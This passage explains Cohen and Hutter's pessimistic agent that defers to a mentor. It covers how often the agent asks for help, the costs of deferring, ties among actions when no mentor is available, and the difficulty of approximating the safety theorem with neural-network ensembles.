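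The comparison between the agent and its mentor starts from the agent's current state. If the agent has already driven into a ditch, matching the mentor means doing as well as the mentor would from that ditch.

Under the same assumptions, the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent asks the mentor only if some plausible pair of models predicts that the mentor would do better, and in the long run no plausible pair predicts this. The forced requests also stop eventually, because the agent keeps receiving positive rewards, so models that predict only zero reward lose their weight.

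### What deferral costs

The proofs include no penalty for asking a mentor for help, but a mentor's time costs money, and a robot waiting for an answer may be blocking a road. They also don't establish how quickly requests become less frequent. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, it would approach zero, consistent with the proofs, but the agent would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

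Fading also doesn't prevent many requests from arriving at once. It describes one agent over a long life, but a whole fleet may meet the same new situation in the same minute, as Waymo's cars did. A designer has to plan for enough mentors to cover that minute, and the average rate of requests is a poor guide to how many that is.

The mentor can make mistakes too, and the safety theorem does not cover the mentor's actions. Still, Cohen and Hutter's mentor has one advantage over a supervisor who approves or vetoes the agent's plans. A person may fail to recognise that an unfamiliar plan leads to disaster, but would be unlikely to come up with that plan and carry it out. Waymo's remote workers were closer to the supervisor, since the cars sent them requests to confirm a crossing.

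### When nobody answers

The agent's definition does not specify an action for when every worst case is 0 and the mentor is away. All policies then tie, so the objective no longer ranks them, as in neurotic breakdown. The definition breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent would not necessarily stand still. In the example at β = 99%, it could just as well cross the bridge, even though the detour ranks above waiting in three of the four models.

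A designer can restore a ranking by lowering β until some action has a positive worst case, much as the crowd-navigation method raised α until a permitted action appeared. At β = 95%, the robot takes the detour. Lowering β weakens the guarantee because the agent now ignores the least likely models, but it uses the agent's knowledge. The designer can instead use a backup controller checked in advance, but this works only where some fallback is known to be safe.

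A permanent lack of a mentor does more damage. Nobody demonstrates new actions, so the agent has no reason to try them, and the result about matching the mentor no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which an extreme worst-case learner did more harm than good.

### From the proof to a working system

Cohen and Hutter do not offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent. Their agent can be run only with a very simple class of models, because updating beliefs over every model in a large class is intractable. They hope that approximations will keep the agent's useful properties.

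All the performance results apply in the limit of infinite time. No regret bound is possible in a fully general environment, because an agent may fall into a trap before it has learned to recognise one. Cohen and Hutter point to a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy that bounds an agent's total losses in an environment with traps under narrower assumptions: the agent has an expert mentor and a finite list of models that contains the true one.

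Approximating the safety theorem looks harder. A practical agent would probably replace the full set of world-models with an ensemble of several neural networks trained on the same data. The theorem depends on doom models, which fit all past data perfectly and predict disaster after one particular new event. Nothing in ordinary training pushes a network toward such a prediction, so an ensemble would seldom include a doom model. The designer could add doom models by hand, but only for events somebody had already thought of.
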